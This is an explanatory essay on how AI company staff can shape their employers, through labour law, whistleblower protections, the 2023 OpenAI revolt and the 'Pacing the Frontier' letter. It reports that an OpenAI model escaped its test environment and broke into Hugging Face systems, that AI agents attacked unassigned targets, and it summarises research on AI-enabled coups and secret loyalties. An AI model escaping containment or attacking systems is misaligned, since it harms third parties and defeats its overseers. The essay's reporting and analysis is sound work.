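The Google employees dismissed after the 2024 sit-ins over Project Nimbus told the NLRB that their protest directly concerned their working conditions. No ruling on their complaints appears to have been published, and for most of 2025 the board lacked enough members to decide cases. Since 1939 the Supreme Court has allowed employers to dismiss workers who seize the workplace, which weakens the case of those who occupied offices. Those who say they only stood nearby have a better case, but they would also have to show that the protest was about their work.

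### What German works councils can stop

Employees in Germany can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, including much ordinary office software. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. A council can therefore delay a system and often get limits on what data the system collects or who sees the results.

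In 2021 Germany added rules that mention AI by name. Employers must inform works councils about planned uses of AI in good time and discuss the effects on employees. When a council has to assess an AI system, it can bring in an outside expert without having to prove that it needs one, and the employer normally pays.

Even these rights have gaps. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT through private accounts in a web browser. The employer could not see what staff typed, so it could not use the accounts to monitor them. The court might have decided differently if the employer had supplied the accounts and kept the logs.

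None of this gives a works council a veto over what the company sells. In firms with more than 100 permanent employees, a committee appointed by the council receives information about finances, production and investment plans, but it can only discuss them. Works councils cannot call strikes, and German unions have traditionally been able to strike only for aims that a collective agreement could contain, so a strike over foreign policy is risky in Germany too.

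German law comes closest to giving employees a say over products through board seats. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints top management and can reserve major decisions for its own approval. The shareholders normally choose the chair, who can break a tie, so the workers' representatives cannot block a military contract by themselves, but they can demand reasons and seek support from other directors. The DeepMind researcher who wanted a seat on Alphabet's board was asking for something similar, but a German subsidiary's board would have little control over what an American parent sells.

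### Turning an objection into a term of employment

Workers can sometimes get around these limits by asking for a rule about their own work. Hollywood's writers, for example, won rules on pay and credit, though they failed to ban AI scripts. A union at an AI company could ask for the right to know a project's intended customer before joining it, or for paid time to review its risks. Both requests are easier to present as working conditions than a ban on military sales. Disclosure would also have helped the Google staff who learned of the Pentagon contract too late.

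A right to refuse projects is a limited check on how AI is used. If 98% of the 1,200 people in London refused a project, the remaining 24 might be enough to do the work. A bigger problem is that the Pentagon can now use Google's general-purpose models, so a researcher who makes Gemini better at reading images or planning may improve it for military users without ever joining a military project. To avoid contributing, that researcher would have to refuse all work on Gemini, and Google is unlikely to agree to that in any contract.

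## Can staff tell the public about dangers inside an AI company?

Employees with no legal right to bargain over a product may still be able to warn outsiders about it. This has become easier since early 2024, when people leaving OpenAI could lose shares worth millions of dollars for criticising the company. California and the European Union now protect some reports to officials. An employee who goes to a newspaper usually has much less protection, and some of the companies' promises to tolerate criticism are not binding.

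### Why outsiders depend on insiders

A company that trains a frontier model knows a lot about it that outsiders can't easily find out, such as how it behaved in early tests, which tests the company cut short, and what staff use it for before release. Outside researchers can test a model once it is on sale, and some get earlier access on terms the company sets. The public relies on the company's own reports or its employees for much of the rest. One Google DeepMind employee told the Washington Post that speaking out is often "the only way that people find out about the harms" (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

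Whistleblower laws protect employees from punishment for reporting wrongdoing, but most were written to cover illegal acts. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress protected people who report corporate fraud, and it added protections in finance after the 2008 crisis. Unlike an accountant who finds false figures, an AI researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may not be able to point to a law being broken.

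In a recent example from Sayidali and colleagues, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told a government agency.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement included a non-disparagement clause, which barred departing employees from ever criticising the company. According to Piper's article, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

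A company normally has to pay departing employees extra for their silence. OpenAI instead threatened to take back pay that employees had already earned, so their silence cost it nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, risked nearly $2m, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Someone with the same stake and only a one-in-ten chance of losing it would still face an expected loss of nearly $200,000, while almost all the benefit of their warning would go to other people, a severe case of the problem Olson described.

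OpenAI dropped the policy within about a week of Piper's article. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity, but Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and carried his signature. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

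OpenAI had good reasons to give in quickly. It paid researchers partly in equity, and rivals could have told recruits that its equity was not safe. Dropping the threat did it little harm by comparison.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover risks that were still legal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

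1. The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding pay that someone has already earned.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let current and former employees raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising a concern have failed.

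Companies and lawmakers have adopted the first two more fully than the others.

| Principle | What companies have done | What laws require |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism | OpenAI withdrew its threat to equity in 2024; Google removed its clause from new contracts in 2026 | California bars contracts that stop certain safety staff from reporting to officials |
| Anonymous reporting | OpenAI and Anthropic set up internal channels | California requires large developers to have an internal channel |
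| Public criticism | Anthropic promised in 2024 not to use non-disparagement clauses to block it | EU and British law protect some public disclosures |
| Publishing confidential information as a last resort | No frontier AI company is known to have agreed | EU and British law protect it under strict conditions |

In July 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and said it would not enforce them. That October, it added a commitment about such clauses to its safety policy. The company can rewrite that policy, as Google rewrote its AI Principles.

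The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee decide when confidentiality ends. Companies have legitimate secrets. For example, a full report on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might itself help someone make one. But without this principle, an employee whose managers and regulators ignore a warning has no protected way to show the public the evidence for it.

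### DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google's clause became widely known in autumn 2026 through Sofia Liguori, the engineer from the DeepMind union drive who resigned over military work. Her own job was to help electricity grids run more efficiently. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working in April, the day after the Pentagon deal was announced, by taking sick leave and holiday.

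She had first tried to change things from inside Google. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager refused to let her team discuss Project Nimbus at a meeting. When she posted news articles about it internally, Google deleted those containing the word "genocide", citing a ban on aggressive language. She formally resigned on 20 October and spoke to the press, although her contract banned her for life from disparaging Google. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that "being sued by Google is different".

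International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that two DeepMind researchers resigned over military work, which led British colleagues to check their contracts for the lifetime gag clause. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it, according to Wilkins, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee argued that the clause would "intimidate people" even if Google could not enforce it.

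By early November Google had made some concessions. It told the Washington Post that it was removing the clause from new contracts and did not plan to enforce it against people who had left, but it had not changed existing contracts, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Breese reports that an executive also told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left.

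New employees are better protected than existing ones, because their contracts contain no clause for Google to enforce. Existing employees, who probably know more about current models, have only a statement of what Google intends. An English court might hold the company to that statement if someone had relied on it, but a former employee would find out only if Google sued them. The statement also does not protect people who criticise Google while they still work there.

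Within about three weeks of Liguori's resignation, Google agreed to let people criticise the company, though it had refused for years to give up the Nimbus contract. Google loses much less by allowing criticism than by giving up a contract of that size.

The concession also leaves Google's confidentiality rules in place. Liguori could object to the military contracts without revealing any secrets because the press had already reported them. A researcher who wanted to publish the results of a failed safety test would have to reveal confidential information, and Google could still sue over that.

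### A badly run safety test

Suppose an engineer learns how colleagues tested whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company's published safety policy promises 100 attempts at each task, but the team made only ten, saw no successes and reported that the model had passed. If the model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, the team would have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes in ten attempts, but less than a 1% chance in 100.

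The engineer knows only that the company hasn't properly checked whether the model is dangerous. Whistleblower laws generally protect reports of a danger or a breach of the law, so they may not cover a report of inadequate testing.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, so making ten attempts instead of the promised 100 would probably break the law. A vaguer policy would leave staff with less to report. If it had promised only "appropriate testing", the engineer would probably need reasonable cause to believe that the company's work posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1bn in damage.

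California's SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues who can deal with the problem. But it covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so someone who trains models might not qualify. The state's general whistleblower law would still protect that person for reporting a suspected breach of SB 53, but not for reporting a danger that broke no law.

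**New York.** State laws mostly protect only reports of illegal acts, but Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as the exception. Its general whistleblower law also covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The engineer would normally have to try to tell the company before going to a public body. The state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027. It will matter mainly because it creates new safety duties, and the engineer could report a breach of those duties under the general law.

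**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. Ten attempts might break that rule whatever the company's policy promised, though experts could disagree about how many are enough. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in Paris could tell the company, a national authority or the AI Office, which supervises these models for the EU. If nobody took appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases, the engineer could go to the press and remain protected. In an emergency, the engineer could do so immediately. But many frontier researchers work in California or London, where they generally cannot rely on the directive.

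British law protects disclosures about a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened. It also cancels any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, so Google could not use its clause against one. But the engineer must reasonably believe that the danger is "likely", and in *Kraus v Penna* an appeal tribunal took that to mean more probable than not. An engineer who saw a 5% chance that the model would contribute to thousands of deaths might have no protection. The disclosure must also contain information, so a general moral criticism of a company's customers may not qualify.

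| Where the engineer works | Whom they may tell | Would the bad test count? | May they tell the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Probably, if it broke the company's published policy | Not under SB 53 |
| New York | The company, then a public body | If it broke a law or created a specific danger | Not under the whistleblower law |
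| European Union | The company, national authorities, the AI Office | Probably, if it fell below the state of the art | If officials fail to act, or in an emergency |
| Britain | The company or a designated regulator | If it broke a legal duty or made harm likely | Only if strict conditions are met |

If the company falsely told investors that the model had passed, an American engineer may also be able to report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the sale of shares and forbids companies to obstruct such reports. This would help only if the false claim mattered to investors, no matter how much it mattered to everyone else.

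Even a protected engineer could lose their job and then struggle to prove why. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 makes such cases easier for covered employees to prove. Once they show that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

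### What Congress might change

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees nationwide who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to the government or within their company. They would not need to identify a broken law. Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest federal proposal, partly because its threshold is lower than California's "catastrophic" one. The engineer with the bad test would have a better case under the bill, but might still have to explain why an inadequate test is itself a specific danger.

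The bill had not passed by August 2026. That June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment also covers contractors, so it could help people like Ed Stackhouse, the rater who lost his job at a Google contractor after warning Congress about Google's chatbot.

A separate bill from October would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies that the Federal Trade Commission regulates, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky in *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The commission polices deceptive claims to consumers, so the bill might help an engineer whose company advertised the result of the bad test.

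The Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft from June 2026, could weaken protection in California. It would forbid AI companies from retaliating against employees who report violations of federal AI laws. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the draft lacks California's requirements to tell staff about their rights and give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

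The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two sponsors, argues in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn the leading state whistleblower protections into national standards. That would help engineers in states with weak laws. Engineers in California might lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, although a court could decide that SB 53's whistleblower rules regulate employment rather than AI development and leave them in force. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrows its block on state laws.

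## Can the staff of AI companies slow the development of frontier AI?

Warning the public about a model doesn't stop the company from training the next one. Staff can sometimes force a frontier company to do what they want. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees got their dismissed chief executive reinstated within five days, but they used that power to keep the company on its existing course. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of rival companies asked the US government to prepare for a slowdown in AI development, but they demanded nothing of their employers. Some companies have since slowed parts of their work, apparently for other reasons.

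### The revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI started as a non-profit, and in 2023 a non-profit board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The directors' first duty was to make sure that AI benefited humanity, even at investors' expense. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave the public no details.

Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered Altman a job. On 20 November OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to follow him there unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped to dismiss Altman on 17 November. OpenAI soon announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

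The threat to leave worked partly because almost everyone made it. A company can replace people at the illustrative $500,000 each used earlier only if enough colleagues remain to recruit and train them. At that price, replacing 700 people would cost $350m, a small sum for a company that investors were about to value at $86bn. But with nine in ten gone, too few people would have remained to rebuild the staff, and the directors would have kept little besides the company's name and some software.

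The threat was also credible because the signers said Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Microsoft already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and supplied OpenAI's computers, so the signers could have resumed similar work there quickly. If the directors had held out, the work would probably have continued at Microsoft, outside the non-profit's control.

Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares to investors at the $86bn valuation and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Shares usually give researchers a reason not to make trouble, but here they gave each employee a personal reason to sign, which eased the problem Olson described. Once most colleagues had signed, signing carried little risk, and refusing may have felt riskier.

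The revolt is the strongest display of staff power at any frontier AI company, and it defeated the board, the one body inside OpenAI meant to restrain the company. The employees may not have been overruling a decision about safety, since a law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not prompted the dismissal. But any later board that wanted to slow OpenAI down would have to consider whether the staff would let it.

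Some former employees later urged regulators to halt OpenAI's planned restructuring and keep the non-profit in control, in a letter reported by Fortune. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in charge. The attorneys general had legal powers over the restructuring that the former employees lacked.

### What *Pacing the Frontier* requested

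Employees of several companies addressed the pace of development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

The letter's only request is that the US government back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. The signers feared that such automation could speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results. They also wrote that every company and country was under competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

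On the first day 1,134 people signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A later copy of the letter shows 1,386 signatures by September. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind signed on the first day. At OpenAI that is about one employee in 30, compared with nine in ten during the 2023 revolt.

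The signers were unusually senior, and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of its other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sutskever, who had since left OpenAI to found his own company, also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", but this statement did not commit it to any action before then.

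The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they neither asked their employers for a promise nor threatened to resign. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that many signers wanted only the option of slowing down later, not a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, accused the signers of "softpedaling". He disliked phrases such as "emerging risks", which could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was vague but thought this was deliberate and correct, because it allowed people who disagreed about the size of the danger to sign the same letter. The organisers had accepted a weaker demand in order to get more and better-known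 signers. This seems reasonable for a first letter, but it also made the letter easy for companies to endorse.

### Staff power or company lobbying?

The letter could have been lobbying, with companies using their employees' reputations to get rules they already wanted. Its backers included a chief executive, which would be odd if the letter were meant to restrain the company.

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking the government for something their leaders had already requested. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Soon afterwards, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development, in a memo quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.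 The day after the letter appeared, Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language.

Companies can also profit from regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, later called Amodei's legislative proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of compliance while firms making many small, specialised models could not. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly ones that users can download and alter. Sacks's argument is therefore a better case for lighter rules on harmless models than for no rules.

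The other reading is that employees asked the government for a way to restrain their own employers. If the government creates one, the companies will find it awkward to oppose a measure that their leading scientists requested. Some signers may have felt at risk despite the endorsements. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, shows that 267 people, nearly a quarter of the signers, signed anonymously, though some may have just wanted privacy.

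Some employees went well beyond their companies' statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. "We Will Not Be Divided" was an earlier attempt to create common knowledge, in that case for the Pentagon negotiations.

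The lobbying reading fits the letter better, because the staff asked their employers for nothing and most risked little by signing. The interests of staff and employers may diverge later, and there were signs of this by November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people of internal debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and some people wanted to stop training new ones. They feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Management has rejected the demand to stop, which Amodei calls "infeasible and undesirable". The debates have not yet led to any public campaign or resignation threat.

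### What happened after the letter

At OpenAI, which slowed down first, incidents seem to have influenced management more than employees did. By the end of July, Altman had said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause model training. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety concerns that people inside the company raised months before its models started attacking other companies.

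On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown across the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took the letter's phrase for its title and linked to the letter, but gave two other reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of AI agents could attack targets that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed three steps:

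1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Three days later, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

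On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, but it leaves the companies to police themselves, and nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start". The administration also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is closer to the international effort that the letter's signers wanted. VandeHei and Allen found that by 2 December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

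In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve future ones. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model so that it could improve the model's alignment and guard it better against theft. Anthropic would also try a 14-day version of the waiting period. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when new shareholders might have preferred to hear about growth.

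### How much time did the delay buy?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Both can be true, because six weeks would use up nearly half of Anthropic's lead if it were three months ahead of a rival, but its researchers keep working during the delay, so the company does not lose six weeks of progress. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

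The waiting periods could do more, because they would apply to every new frontier model.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it would delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait for each model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
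| 60–90-day wait for each model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |

These are Lifland's medians, and he says the uncertainty around the longer waits is high. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found similar delays to superintelligence, of 37 days for the short wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. But they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their estimate is not an independent check. They explain that a company can continue its research with the best model it already uses, which is only slightly behind the new one.

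Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of these measures would add close to that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

### What can staff take credit for?

The evidence counts against giving the letter much credit. Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for ways to slow AI before the letter appeared, OpenAI paused because of incidents, and Amodei gave other reasons for writing his September essay. Anthropic says it delayed pretraining to meet a higher standard of safety. Its staff may have argued for that standard in private without Amodei mentioning it, but no public evidence shows that they forced the decision.

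The letter showed that people at competing companies shared a worry, and it gave the debate a milder word than "pause". This may have made it easier for executives to agree with one another in September, but nobody can measure that effect, and it produced no binding terms.

The best evidence that workers influence these decisions comes from recruitment. Amodei wrote that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He said those companies then became more interested in the practice "almost without fail". In his account, scarce researchers used their marketplace power before they had started the job. Amodei has an interest in telling this story, since it flatters Anthropic and may attract recruits. Even if he is right, a rival will more readily copy a practice that requires little sacrifice, such as letting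 in outside evaluators, than give up months of progress.

### Why slowing one company achieves little

In a simple example, two companies, A and B, can each race or slow down. Each company's business is worth 10 points if both make the same choice. If only one races, its business is worth 16 points and the other's is worth 4. An AI accident would harm both companies, whichever one caused it. This danger takes 6 points from each company if both race, 5 if only one does and 1 if neither does. These numbers are illustrative and are based on the assumption that the danger depends mostly on the fastest company. Subtracting the points lost to danger from the value of each business gives the following results.

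| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets −1, B gets 11 |
| A races | A gets 11, B gets −1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B slows, A gets 11 by racing and 9 by slowing. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and −1 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whether B slows or races, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 4 each, although each would get 9 if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios used for the position of the AI companies.

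Suppose A's employees care only about the danger and have enough power to slow their company. Slowing A reduces the danger from 6 to 5 if B keeps racing, but from 5 to 1 if B has also slowed, which is four times as much. Management is also harder to persuade while B races, because A would lose 5 points by slowing and the staff would have to threaten it with a greater loss. Once both companies have agreed to slow, A gains only 2 points by breaking the agreement, so the threat of losing slightly more than 2 would be enough to make A keep it. Staff at both companies could therefore protect a joint slowdown with much less power than either group would need to make its company slow alone.

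Resigning is a weaker threat for staff who want to slow AI development than it was for OpenAI's staff in 2023. That threat was credible because the staff could all move to Microsoft and continue their work. A researcher who wants slower progress achieves little by taking the same skills to a rival. They would have to leave frontier research altogether, give up much more money, and hope that enough colleagues did the same before companies automated the work.

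Employees can also change how dangerous their executives think racing is. If the danger in the example counted four times as much, a company that raced while the other slowed would get −4 instead of 11, and two companies that slowed together would get 6 each. Each company would then want to slow if it trusted the other to slow too, but it would still race if it expected the other to race, because being left behind would be slightly worse. Common knowledge of the kind Schulman wanted could then be enough to start a slowdown, provided each company could check what the other was doing.

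If executives do not fear the danger that much, a government could add a penalty. Under the original numbers, a company that expected its rival to comply with an agreed slowdown would gain 2 points by racing. If it lost 10 points when caught, a 20% chance of detection would cancel out that gain. If it expected its rival to cheat, it would comply only if the chance of detection was above 50%. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would make detection more likely, which is why Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

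Companies may need a government's help even if they all want an agreement. Competitors who agree to limit output risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. A government can also bind companies whose employees have not organised. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from the letter.

American law can't bind companies in China. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead, so the two governments would probably have to agree. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate.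 Amodei rejects a pause because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Sutskever wrote in his comment on the letter that pacing works only if it is international, and that a badly designed system could make things worse. Staff at American companies can press their own government to negotiate, but their threats to resign give Chinese companies no reason to slow down.

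## Will AI take away the leverage that workers have?

An AI company has to take its researchers' threats seriously only while it needs their work, and the models they build are doing more and more of it. Anyone whose power comes from being able to refuse may eventually face the same problem. So far, AI seems to have hurt young job seekers more than people who already have jobs, and there is little evidence that employers have used it to break strikes. The leading AI researchers are still hard to replace, but ordinary engineers at the same companies have probably lost some leverage already.

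### The argument from lost cooperation

A president who wants to jail opponents needs police to arrest them and guards to hold them. A factory owner needs people to run the machines. If enough of these people refuse, the plan fails. Several writers fear that AI will remove this check, and their argument has four steps:

1. Rulers and owners have needed many people's cooperation to get what they want.
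2. Those people can therefore restrain them by refusing, or just by seeming likely to refuse.
3. AI that does the same work makes their cooperation unnecessary.
4. Refusing then achieves nothing, even if people keep the legal right to do it.

Three works from 2025 make versions of this argument, but they differ over who would end up with the power and whether anyone would have to plan it.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, is about small groups that seize power deliberately. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but a leader could use sufficiently capable AI instead. Davidson and his colleagues worry about AI systems that obey a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties built into them, and a few people having sole access to the most capable models. The plotters could be executives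 of an AI company, so it also matters whether the company's own engineers refuse to help.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how workers could lose leverage without anyone planning it. In its scenario, companies adopt AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that hold back lose business to those that don't. Unions lose leverage because employers can use AI instead of union members. Governments have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gave them a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits might care less about its citizens, as some oil-rich states do. It could use those taxes to pay everyone an income, but that would give it economic leverage over them.

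*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) also compares AI to oil, but focuses on the owners of capital. Rich people currently struggle to turn money into results, because the most talented workers are rare, hard to identify and often committed to goals that money can't change. Anyone who can pay for the computers could copy an equally talented AI and put it to work on anything its training allows. Drago and Laine think the best default outcome is a much richer and more unequal version of Norway, where a huge income that owes little to labour still benefits everyone.

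The danger of a coup could come before the economic dangers, because a plotter needs AI to replace only soldiers, officials and certain engineers, while the economic dangers require it to replace most workers. Those workers might also get little warning. In a simplified scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI can do every task, so good pay would not prove that workers' position was safe.

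*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The past year gives little reason to expect progress to stop. But the scenarios also require companies and governments to trust AI with the work, and gaining that trust may take longer than building the AI.

### Hiring, layoffs and pay

Industrial robots have been taking over people's work for longer than AI has, so there is a longer record of their effects. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) summarises studies from three countries with quite different results. American areas more exposed to robots lost jobs and pay. In Germany, robots displaced factory workers, but total local employment did not fall by a similar amount, because service industries took people on and fewer young workers entered manufacturing. In Japan, cheaper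 robots helped firms expand their output and employ more people.

Early evidence on generative AI looks most like the German case. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used American payroll records to study the jobs most exposed to AI. They found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in those jobs had fallen by about 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, while employment of more experienced workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. Other factors, such as the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom, may explain part of the fall. The study is also more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

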